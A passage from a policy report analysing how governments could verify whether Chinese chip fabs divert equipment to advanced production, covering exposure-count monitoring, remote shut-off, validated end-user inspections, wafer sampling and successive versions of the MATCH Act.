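| Orders for parts and upgrades | Maker, unless the fab buys elsewhere | Faster wear, or upgrades that improve overlay |
| Laser pulses, faults and running time | Fab, and the maker if the fab agrees to monitoring | More exposures per wafer |
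| Overlay settings and measurements | Fab | Tighter limits and more measurements |
| Recipes, masks and wafer histories | Fab | Sidewall patterning and finer features |

The signs that equipment makers can see most easily, such as parts orders and upgrades, are also the most ambiguous. A busy 28 nm fab wears out parts quickly too, and it may buy an overlay upgrade to reduce defects. Recipes would be much better evidence, but fabs guard them most closely. A fab whose recipes repeatedly coat and etch sidewalls to make very fine lines is unlikely to be making only 28 nm logic chips.

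### Counting exposures

Exposure counts are a compromise, because they give some information about the process without disclosing the recipe. Suppose a 28 nm wafer needs 6 immersion exposures and a 7 nm wafer needs 34. These assumptions are van den Brink's step counts for the finest layers, and real processes vary. The maker could take the number of exposures from the scanner's log, or estimate it from the laser data by dividing the number of fields exposed by the number on a 300 mm wafer, which is about 100.

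For a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, the totals would be:

| Wafers started | Immersion exposures | Exposures per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at 28 nm | 60,000 | 6 |
| 9,000 at 28 nm and 1,000 at 7 nm | 88,000 | 8.8 |
| 5,000 at 28 nm and 5,000 at 7 nm | 200,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 at 7 nm | 340,000 | 34 |

If s is the share of wafers that the fab makes at 7 nm, then:

exposures per wafer = 6 × (1 − s) + 34 × s = 6 + 28s

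A ratio of 8.8 therefore implies that 10 percent of the wafers are 7 nm. Overlay measurements would rise even more steeply. A 28 nm wafer needs 7 and a 7 nm wafer about 62, by van den Brink's counts, so the same 10 percent would raise the average from 7 to 12.5. However, a fab can choose to measure fewer wafers, which makes the overlay ratio easier to manipulate.

The calculation works for a fab that makes one kind of older chip and reports its figures honestly, but mixed production makes it much less reliable. Older chips differ in how many exposures they need, and a fab sometimes strips a badly aligned layer and exposes it again. If an average of 6 to 8 exposures per wafer is considered normal, a fab whose 28 nm wafers actually average 6 could make 7 percent of its wafers at 7 nm and stay within that range. In a fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month, that is about 2,900 wafers, similar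 to the few thousand that Huali reportedly planned.

The fab also reports the number of wafers started. A fab with 88,000 exposures could claim 14,700 starts instead of 10,000, which would bring the ratio of exposures to starts back down to 6. To catch this, the scanner maker would need wafer counts from cleaning tools or implanters, which other companies make.

Neighbouring fabs could hide advanced chip production by splitting the steps between them. If one fab made 6 of the 34 exposures on each 7 nm wafer and counted every wafer it received as a start, it would report 6 exposures per wafer start. If it only deposited and etched the sidewall films, its scanners would record no exposures for those wafers.

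The simplest way for a fab to evade this monitoring is to withhold a scanner's log. Making 3,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would take 102,000 immersion exposures, which one scanner could handle at half its rated speed. The fab could disconnect that scanner and share complete logs from all the others. The scanner's laser would still wear out, so the maker might notice the orders for replacement parts, but only if the fab kept buying them from the same supplier.

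### Relocation locks and remote shut-off

Makers of metal-cutting machine tools have gone beyond monitoring to disabling machines that are moved. In December 2007 the Japanese company Mazak said that it had begun fitting relocation detectors to every new machine, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007). If the owner moves the machine, it won't run until Mazak supplies a unique pass code, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) describes a similar system that also reacts to excessive vibration. DMG MORI's *Export control* describes GPS-based detectors on all of the company's machines.

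Locks like these could have made it harder to use the machine tools that CATIC sent to Nanchang in the 1990s. They would also suit chipmaking tools that a company orders for a mature fab and then installs at an advanced one. The House Select Committee on the CCP has proposed that BIS require location tracking in "appropriate" chipmaking tools, so that makers can keep checking where the tools are and report suspected violations to BIS. But neither a lock nor a tracker would stop or detect a fab that left an etcher in place and started using it on wafers for advanced chips.

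ASML already monitors its EUV machines. In 2026 it gave officials in Washington a document, described by TechSpot, to counter suspicion that one had reached China. In it, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. ASML also said that it automatically detects interruptions, abnormal behaviour and lost connections across the fleet, and that customers can't move a machine without its help.

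ASML had an interest in making its monitoring sound reliable. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), senior US officials said anonymously that they had indications the company was not acting in good faith, but they gave no evidence. Even if the monitoring works as ASML described, it covers machines that Chinese fabs cannot buy. An alarm for a lost connection is also of little use once a machine is decommissioned, because the machine no longer needs to be connected.

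Remote disabling is less certain. In 2024, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely shut down TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. TNW (2024) reported that the shutdown would work through software updates that the machines need during maintenance. ASML declined to comment, and the reports did not claim that it could do the same to the immersion scanners that Chinese fabs use.

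A fab could try to defeat a remote shut-off by disconnecting the machine. Software that stops working unless the maker renews it would avoid this problem, because the fab would need the maker's cooperation to keep the machine running. For immersion scanners, etchers and deposition tools, this is best treated as a proposal. It would be easiest to build into new tools, since a fab hiding misuse could refuse the update on its existing ones. The maker would still need evidence of misuse before refusing to renew.

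These systems also carry cyber risks. Anyone who broke into a maker's network might be able to stop factories in several countries or steal their data. In MTDCNC's *CRA regulation*, Mazak advises making sure that machine tools cannot reach the internet. A pass code can still work on an offline machine because staff can type it in by hand, but continuous remote monitoring needs some kind of connection.

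### Why makers may not look or report

Fabs have lawful reasons to withhold machine logs. Data that could reveal 7 nm production could also reveal output, defects and customers' orders to a toolmaker that supplies the fab's competitors. A monthly total of exposures reveals less but is easier to falsify.

Equipment makers that report a customer would risk losing service income as well as future sales. Maintenance and upgrades brought ASML €2.76 billion worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 percent of its revenue, according to figures in TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), issued after a Dutch book about the company came out, denied that ASML had offered to act on behalf of any government. A reputation for informing on customers would hurt its business with many customers besides those it reported.

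American suppliers have another reason not to examine their customers' fabs closely, since knowing that a fab is advanced triggers the licence requirement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind". But a toolmaker that has never had access to its customers' recipes can plausibly say it is following normal commercial practice. A government that wanted better monitoring would probably have to require it of toolmakers and their competitors, so that fabs could not choose whichever supplier monitored them least.

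Avellar and Grunewald favour checks by private companies because BIS has too little money and outdated technology. Their paper is about AI chips. They rate several ways of checking where chips are as highly effective, but rate the effectiveness of their two ways of checking how chips are used as low for one and medium for the other.

Chinese law makes reporting riskier for toolmakers. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A toolmaker that collected logs for maintenance and then passed them to BIS could break this rule. Storing the logs abroad might not solve the problem, because China also restricts exports of data it considers "important", and officials could classify chip fab data that way.

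Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue. A fab that lost its supplies after an engineer's report could try to sue the equipment maker's Chinese subsidiary under this law. It is unclear how Chinese courts would apply either law to tool logs, so a cautious company might not risk sharing them.

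The same laws would apply to the engineers. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers directly for work in China, and that toolmakers commonly use subcontractors too. An engineer in Shanghai who recognised a 7 nm process would have to consider the personal consequences of telling a foreign employer, especially one that might inform the US government.

### Keeping or ending service

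American toolmakers already need a licence to service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, while the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service tools there. In 2024 the Dutch government considered letting ASML's licences for repairs and spare parts lapse at the end of the year, Evertiq reported. The MATCH Act would press both countries to stop their companies from servicing tools in the fabs it covers.

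Supporters of a service ban expect it to do more damage than another limit on sales. Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that chipmaking tools degrade rapidly without constant maintenance, so ending service would reduce the value of every ASML DUV scanner in China. Patel and colleagues estimated that a full cut-off would cripple fabs in six months. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think the tools would be inoperable within a year, but its author doubts that the fabs would stop running. None of these sources cites a test of a tool running without support.

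The evidence from the available cases is mixed. Fujian Jinhua's shutdown is weak evidence about established fabs, because its plant was new and it lost supplies as well as engineers. Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but immersion scanners use a different, simpler light source.

SMIC is a better example of how an established fab copes. The United States restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, and three years later SMIC was making chips with its N+3 process. It very probably still used American etchers and deposition tools, though stockpiled parts, other vendors or licensed work may have kept them running. Its progress is evidence that such tools can keep running for more than a year after the maker's lawful support becomes scarce. It provides little evidence about scanners, because ASML could continue to service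 those.

Service engineers may be easier to replace than lasers and other parts that wear out. ChinaTalk predicts that if ASML and Tokyo Electron leave, fabs will hire many of the companies' local engineers, probably at higher salaries. These engineers would see as much as before, but they would no longer report to a foreign company. It is unclear whether Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton could still supply lasers, though the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might provide substitutes. According to ChinaTalk, advanced Chinese chipmaking might not recover for some years if ASML's scanners failed.

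A general service ban could hurt production of older chips first. By the earlier rough estimate, China could make its advanced logic chips with about 42 of its roughly 350 immersion scanners. If parts ran short, fabs could take them from some of the other 300 or so to keep the advanced lines going. This would not work for every part, because models differ and some components would already be worn. Competing companies might also refuse to give up their machines. But the Chinese government would probably let other lines stop before the advanced ones.

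A narrower ban would avoid some of this damage and preserve more of the makers' knowledge. Officials lose relatively little information by ending service at a fab they already know makes advanced chips. They need the engineers most in fabs that claim to make only older chips. ASML said in 2024 that a ban on servicing some high-end tools would not significantly affect its finances from 2025 to 2030, because it would involve only a few Chinese fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says the MATCH Act's restrictions on sales and servicing put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

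Under the narrower ban, a mature fab that still receives parts can pass them to an advanced one, and a fab that fears losing service has more reason to keep engineers away from its advanced work. The House committee suggests a different exception that would let BIS license service in advanced fabs if it is needed to protect the integrity of a controlled tool, such as some lithography machines. That would keep some foreign engineers in those fabs, but it would also help keep those machines running.

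A government could also allow ASML to supply parts only to fabs that share exposure counts from every scanner and let engineers check the serial numbers. A fab that makes only 28 nm chips might accept this to protect its production, while a refusal would give officials a reason to investigate. The Chinese government could forbid all fabs to accept, in which case a refusal would be little evidence of diversion. Fabs would also have less reason to accept as Chinese companies learned to make the parts themselves. Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects the MATCH Act to speed up China's development of competing technology.

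## Inspections with the factory's consent

Since 2007 the United States has let some foreign buyers receive American goods without a licence for each shipment if they keep records and admit inspectors. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC supplied their fabs in China this way until the end of 2025. The programme is the closest existing model for a deal in which a fab accepts monitoring in return for tools. But its records mainly show where the goods are and who has them, not which chips a fab makes with them.

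### The validated end-user programme

BIS calls an approved buyer a validated end-user. According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, any organisation in China or India may apply, and a supplier may apply on its behalf. The process works like this:

1. **Application.** The company describes its owners, its subsidiaries and any ties to governments or armed forces. It also lists every item it wants, with technical specifications, planned use and the address where it will use the item, as set out in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a letter accepting the limits on use and agreeing to visits by US officials.
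2. **Decision.** A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy has 30 days to decide once its members have the complete application. Approval takes a unanimous vote but removal only a majority, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. Under BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the committee considers the company's past conduct, its technology roadmap and its relationships with other companies.
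3. **Listing.** BIS publishes the approved sites and the items that each may receive. The company may not move those items to an unapproved site, even one of its own.
4. **Shipment.** The supplier obtains a written certification from the company before the first delivery and tells it which goods arrive under the programme.
5. **Records and reviews.** BIS reviews the records periodically and can inspect them on site. The company must promptly report any significant change in the facts it gave when it applied.

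In its application template, BIS tells companies to record the location, quantity, value and fate of the items they receive. These records do not show which wafers a tool has processed. BIS can add conditions for a particular company, including regular reports on use, but the regulation does not require such reports from fabs. It does require data centres, which BIS admitted to a separate branch of the programme in 2024, to report twice a year on their inventory, their customers and how they use their computing power.

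### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

In October 2022 BIS waived its new equipment controls for the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean memory makers. A year later it widened their existing approvals under the programme. The rule in the Federal Register (2023) let Samsung's plant in Xi'an receive anything it needed to make NAND, except EUV equipment and its parts. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi got the same terms for DRAM. BIS also exempted both plants from the end-use rule for advanced chips, so an inspector had no reason to check whether they were making only older chips.

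BIS presented the change as part of a security partnership with South Korea in *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023). TSMC obtained an approval for its fab in Nanjing. In its *2024 Annual Report*, TSMC describes the approval as permanent but warns that the United States might still end it. The fab reportedly makes about 20,000 wafers a month at 16/12 nm and 40,000 at 28/22 nm, according to TrendForce.

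In August 2025 BIS called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), although it dates from 2007. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung, SK Hynix and a Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel from the programme, effective 31 December. BIS gave no reason in the rule and mentioned no breach. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. American officials told TSMC that its Nanjing approval would also end, Fortune (2025) reported.

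BIS planned to license the fabs' existing operations but not expansion or upgrades, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). Just before the approvals expired, the government gave Samsung and SK Hynix licences covering all of 2026, according to The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). TSMC also received a licence and said this would spare its suppliers from applying individually, as Jin and Lee (2025) reported in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*. The new licences work much like the old approvals, except that the companies must obtain new ones every year.

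*美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had not received their 2027 licences by 9 December 2026. SK Hynix was also waiting for permission to ship more American tools to Dalian, where extra production was meant to help pay for a $45 billion project in New York State. Its subsidiary Solidigm has dropped the New York plan, partly because the NAND market has weakened, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

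Samsung and SK Hynix are preparing for less reliable access to American tools. They are spending more through 2027 to upgrade their NAND lines in China (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). They are also evaluating tools from the Chinese company AMEC, though neither has confirmed an order, according to TechNode's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly evaluate Chinese AMEC tools for China fabs* (2026). A fab that can buy more from Chinese toolmakers will accept less monitoring in return for American tools.

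### Why SMIC would probably refuse

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC gave up little by agreeing to inspections. Their approvals covered the chips they already wanted to make, so an inspection would have found nothing forbidden. They are also based in places friendly to the United States and depend on American tools for their much larger operations at home.

An inspector at SMIC would find 7 nm-class production for Huawei, which the US controls are meant to prevent. SMIC would have to give up that business to pass inspection, and could expect at most tools for older chips in return. The Chinese government would also have to let foreigners examine production data that it can classify as important. US approval requires a unanimous vote, so a single department could block it. The 2025 revocations make any offer even less attractive, because companies that had agreed to inspections lost their approvals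 without any published finding against them.

A Chinese fab that really makes only 28 nm chips would be a better candidate, because it has less to hide and needs foreign parts and service. But an unlisted mature fab can now buy basic American tools without a licence, so it would gain nothing by inviting inspectors. To give it a reason to accept them, the United States would first have to restrict those sales and then exempt fabs that agreed to monitoring.

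### An inspection that could establish use

Suppose a fab has 400 tools and agrees to make no chips more advanced than 28 nm. An inspector would first compare the serial numbers of the tools on the factory floor with the toolmakers' delivery lists. A missing tool may have gone to another fab, and an unlisted one may have come from a used-equipment dealer.

A recent case involving AI servers suggests that inspectors need to check more than labels. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to stand in for servers already smuggled to China, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and looking for signs of tampering. A fake etcher would be harder to pass off,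 because the inspector could ask to see it process a wafer.

The inventory shows where the tools are, but the inspector needs the fab's production records to find out what they make. Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, and the fab's software logs the tools, recipes and masks used on each lot. The inspector could choose several tools, ask for a list of every lot they had processed since the last visit, and trace some of those lots through the records from start to finish. The recipes and masks for each lot should match the declared 28 nm process.

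These records cover the months between visits, but the fab could falsify them. The inspector would therefore compare them with purchases of blank wafers and the scanners' exposure counts, and would also take sample wafers. Examining a slice through the transistors under an electron microscope would show whether they have the fins of a 7 nm process. Because fabs form the fins early, most half-finished wafers would have them too. The slice cannot show which etcher cut the fins, so the inspector would still need the lot records to link the wafer to a particular tool.

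The inspector has to choose the wafer lots at short notice. Wafers take months to finish, so a fab given a week's warning could not complete its 7 nm lots, but it could hide them.

### How many tools or wafers to check

Suppose the fab uses 20 of its 400 tools for advanced chips and the inspector draws 30 tools at random. Each draw has a 95 percent chance of missing the diverted ones, so:

chance of drawing at least one = 1 − 0.95³⁰ = about 79 percent

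The exact figure is just under 80 percent, because the inspector would not draw the same tool twice. But drawing a diverted tool helps only if the inspector can recognise the misuse:

| Share of diverted tools the inspector would recognise | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| All | 80% |
| Half | 54% |
| One in ten | 14% |
| None | 0% |

If the fab has moved the tools elsewhere, the top row applies, because the inspector will find empty spaces where they should be. If the tools are still in place, the inspector will learn almost nothing by looking at them, even after checking all 400.

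Wafers make better samples because they carry evidence of the process. Suppose 7 percent of the lots in the fab are 7 nm, a share small enough for exposure counts to miss. If the inspector takes one wafer from each of 30 random lots, the chance of including at least one 7 nm wafer is 1 − 0.93³⁰, or about 89 percent. The inspector would then identify it under the microscope almost every time. This assumes the inspector has a complete list of lots, which is why the comparison with wafer purchases matters.

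### Protecting trade secrets

An inspector who can recognise a 7 nm process could also learn from a competitor's recipes. The fab could reduce that risk by keeping its records and the microscope on its own premises. The inspector would leave with only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether a wafer has fins and whether any lines are closer together than a set limit.

An AI system could screen lot records. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests using one to screen AI developers' code and report only possible violations, without revealing proprietary details to human inspectors. Scher points out that outsiders would need to know that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the system, and the same would be true in a fab.

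The fab could also give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of its records every month. The fingerprint would not reveal their contents, but it would no longer match the records if the fab later altered an entry. This would stop the fab from rewriting a lot's history after the inspector had chosen that lot. It would not expose an entry that was false from the start, so the inspector would still need the wafer samples.

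Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors for AI chip exports, a system that does not yet exist. A Chinese fab might accept auditors from a neutral country more readily than American officials, provided the auditors did not also work for its competitors.

### Monitoring fabs under an AI agreement

Some proposals for international agreements to limit AI development include monitoring the factories that make AI chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for stopping AI training runs that exceed an agreed amount of computing power. It would track critical chipmaking equipment, keep a global registry of computing hardware and limit how many chips factories may produce. They do not assume that governments are ready to agree to this.

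Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research, possibly including research on better AI chips. Monitoring fabs is one of the 28 methods he lists. Only a few companies, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SMIC, make cutting-edge chips, and inspectors could work out a chip's performance from its design or by taking it apart. Scher also suggests stationing full-time auditors at AI developers, modelled on the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector in a fab could notice a change of process that occasional visitors would miss.

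Avellar and Grunewald separate checks on location, user and use. Applied to a fab, the proposals divide as follows:

| What inspectors want to know | Methods in the proposals | What they would examine in a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Location: is the tool where it should be? | Equipment tracking and visits to check serial numbers | Tool inventory |
| User: who controls it? | Registries and ownership checks | Owners, and customers whose wafers it processes |
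| Use: what does it make? | Resident auditors, chip designs and teardowns | Lot records and sampled wafers |

A treaty that limited advanced chips would make it easier to check how equipment is used than the present export rules do. Inspectors would only have to establish whether a fab was making the chips, not when it bought each etcher or what it had promised the supplier. They would also have to look for fabs that a government had not declared, however.

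### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Al Ramiah and colleagues name the nuclear non-proliferation regime as one of their models. Its inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, rely heavily on accounting for material. A plant declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds, and the inspectors compare that figure with what has come in and gone out. If some is missing, the operator has to explain why.

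A fab has no single material that inspectors could account for in this way. Chips at 28 nm and 7 nm are made from the same silicon wafers and with many of the same gases. Inspectors could check that every blank wafer ended up as chips or scrap. This might reveal hidden lots, but it wouldn't show which chips the fab had made. For example, the totals would still balance if an etcher processed 7 nm wafers for a month and then went back to 28 nm.

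A fab is more like a uranium enrichment plant than a plutonium store, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for weapons. Inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant and analyse the particles to find out how far the operator has enriched the uranium. In a fab, they would use microscopy for a similar purpose. But finished wafers leave the building, whereas particles can stay on surfaces long after the enrichment that produced them. The definition of a violation would also be less stable for chips. BIS changed its threshold for advanced DRAM twice within two months, and a treaty would need a way to revise its thresholds too.

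China and the United States, the countries that matter most here, also have fewer obligations under the nuclear regime than most countries. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, each decides which of its civilian plants to open to international inspectors. An agreement on advanced chips would require both to accept inspections at fabs they would rather not open to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this power.

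## Restricting whole companies or countries instead of uses

If officials can't verify how a Chinese fab uses a tool, they can restrict sales by the buyer's country or company, which is easier to check. The sale then no longer depends on the fab's promise about how it will use the tool. A countrywide control blocks a type of tool for every buyer in China. A company-wide control blocks sales to every site of a chosen company, including sites that make only older chips.

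Some controls already apply to a whole country, such as the ban on EUV sales to China, or to named companies, such as the Entity List. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend both kinds of control and press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt them.

### Which routes each design closes

To enforce a countrywide control, investigators have to establish what the tool is and where it went. For a company-wide control, they also need to know who owns or runs the buyer. Only an end-use rule requires evidence of which chips the fab makes and what the supplier knew about them.

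| Diversion route | Countrywide control on a tool | Control on every site of a company |
|---|---|---|
| A mature fab buys the tool, then switches to advanced chips | Closed | Closed for covered companies |
| A company orders the tool for one site and installs it at another | Closed | Closed for covered companies |
| A neighbouring fab with a different owner shares the work | Closed | Open, unless the neighbour is covered too |
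| A newly founded company buys the tool | Closed | Open until officials identify the company |
| A dealer or front company hides the destination | Open | Open |
| A fab upgrades a scanner with separate parts | Open, unless the control includes parts | Closed for direct purchases by covered companies |
| A fab switches a tool it already has | Open | Open |

A countrywide control restricts only the tools on its list. If a government blocks immersion scanners but not etchers, a fab that makes older chips can still buy etchers and use them on advanced wafers. A company-wide control can cover everything down to tubing, but investors can found a new chipmaker faster than officials can investigate it. SiEn, for example, could buy equipment for about six years before BIS listed it.

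Neither design removes the tools already in China. By the earlier rough estimate, China has enough capable scanners to reach its target for advanced wafers without importing more. But under a sales ban, fabs could use more of those scanners for advanced chips only by making less of the memory and older logic that most of them probably make now.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets out this sequence:

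1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, the Commerce and State departments list the tools and fabs it covers.
2. They ask allies that make such tools to block them for all of China, and to refuse all goods and servicing to the covered fabs.
3. After 150 days, they either certify to Congress that every such ally has done this or name the ones that have not.
4. The United States applies its own controls to exports from the countries it has named.
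5. If one of those countries later adopts matching controls, the United States may lift its own.

Step 4 would override the exemptions that now keep most Dutch and Japanese tools outside US rules. The bill would extend US authority to any foreign tool that contains any controlled American content, or a single chip that American technology presumably helped to make. It also allows a less direct method, restricting the American parts that go into foreign tools. ASML would be exposed to such an order because its laser subsidiary, Cymer, is based in San Diego.

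### From the April bill to the June amendment

Later in April, Baumgartner drafted a replacement text of H.R. 8170 for the House Foreign Affairs Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

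| | Bill, 2 April | Committee version, 20 April | Amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered at a minimum | All immersion scanners; three types of etch and deposition tool; tools already restricted for all of China; node-agnostic tools, unless officials exempt them | Listed advanced equipment; immersion scanners; parts and software already under strict licensing | Listed advanced equipment; immersion scanners |
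| Companies covered at every site | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US controls already apply; Chinese toolmakers | Same as committee version |
| Licence applications for tools | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with denial | Licence | Licence |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
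| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The shorter tool list leaves more room for diversion. The April bill presumed that a whole control-list category of node-agnostic tools would be off limits to China. The later versions keep only the scanner entry from that category, apparently without its overlay limit, so it would cover every immersion scanner. Officials could add other tools if they found that China did not make comparable ones in large numbers. Otherwise, an unlisted mature fab could still buy the node-agnostic etchers and deposition tools it needs for multi-patterning.

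The list of companies also shrank. The April bill covered any facility that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had ever owned, and any that was manufacturing at their direction. Unlike the suspended Affiliates Rule, it would have covered a fab that was owned by a city fund but made all its chips for Huawei. But the bill also covered any company with a joint development or similar agreement with one of those five companies or with any Chinese toolmaker. Read literally, it would have cut off a car-chip fab from American goods for helping the Chinese toolmaker AMEC develop an etcher, and that part of the definition was not limited to fabs in China.

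The committee version dropped those partners and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. A Hua Hong fab would be covered only if it made advanced chips, so officials would again have to find out what Fab 6 produces. The wording on SMIC is ambiguous. It refers to facilities of an entity "that is restricted" by US controls on 1 January 2026, and "that is restricted" could describe either the company or the individual facility. If it describes the facility, a SMIC fab built in 2027 might fall outside the company-wide control.

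The April bill would have ended servicing of covered tools throughout China, except in the exempt foreign-owned fabs, and of nearly everything in the covered fabs. It defined servicing to include remote work, software updates and training. The later versions require a licence for servicing but do not directly order officials to deny it, though under a reporting clause officials are expected to review service applications by "the same standard" as exports.

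A longer deadline gives allies more time to change their laws, but it also lets Chinese fabs stockpile more equipment. At its 2024 pace of about 90 immersion scanners a year, China could buy about 37 more in 150 days and 74 in 300 days, the longest deadline the committee version allows. Officials who want an extension have to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

The exemption for foreign-owned fabs barely changed. It applies to fabs, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an, that exist when the act becomes law and remain under owners based outside China. The plant would lose its exemption if Samsung sold it to a Chinese company. Fabs built after the act becomes law would not qualify, even if they were foreign-owned. Exempt fabs would still need their current US licences.

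### The December text

On 8 December 2026 Representative Mike Rogers released the U.S. House of Representatives' defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill includes the MATCH Act, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

This version would control immersion scanners and advanced bonding tools, which join stacked chips, according to the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue rules, as in the original bill. If allies did not follow, US controls would extend to their tools. Existing foreign-owned fabs would remain exempt from the new countrywide equipment controls. The proposal would also affect ASML's servicing in China if diplomacy failed, according to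 Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026).

Christopher McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies can now export to China.

Earlier on 8 December, IO+ had reported that the act might be delayed until 2027 because Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought it too broad and wanted changes first. The defence bill made that report out of date, but the act was still not law as of 9 December. The House still had to vote on the bill, which would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

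The act's effect would also depend on the administration. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that passing the act would not guarantee its implementation. A clause in the committee and June versions supports this view by providing that nothing in the act directs officials to impose unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack "the same practical effect". The clause may be meant to protect American companies from restrictions that their foreign competitors escape. But it is hard to reconcile with the order to extend US controls to those competitors, and an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could cite it.

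### The case for wider controls

Supporters argue that chipmakers have obtained tools for advanced chips by declaring that they would make older ones. They can cite McGuire's testimony that SMIC's new 28 nm sites appeared to be more advanced than declared, and the House committee's suspicions about scanner orders, though neither McGuire nor the committee documented a case of diversion. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, co-sponsored the bill.

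The argument does not depend on a proven case of diversion, because it rests on the harm that mistakes would cause. If a government refuses an immersion scanner to an honest 28 nm fab, ASML loses a sale of about €78 million and the world loses some ordinary chips. If it approves one for a buyer that diverts it to advanced chips, that buyer could process about 1,200 advanced wafers a month on it, at the rough rate used earlier. If a third of the dies are usable, that is about 384,000 Ascend dies a year, almost a quarter of Huawei's target for 2026. A government that cannot tell the two buyers apart may prefer to refuse both.

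The same figures weaken the case for banning only sales. If four or five scanners are enough to meet Huawei's AI target, the hundreds already in China are far more than it needs. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to want limits on servicing too, although there is little evidence on how quickly unserviced scanners fail.

Another argument is that, unless allies matched it, a wider US control would shift more business to foreign suppliers without keeping the tools out of China. ASML and Tokyo Electron already made most of the large toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies in 2024.

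### Dutch objections to US reach

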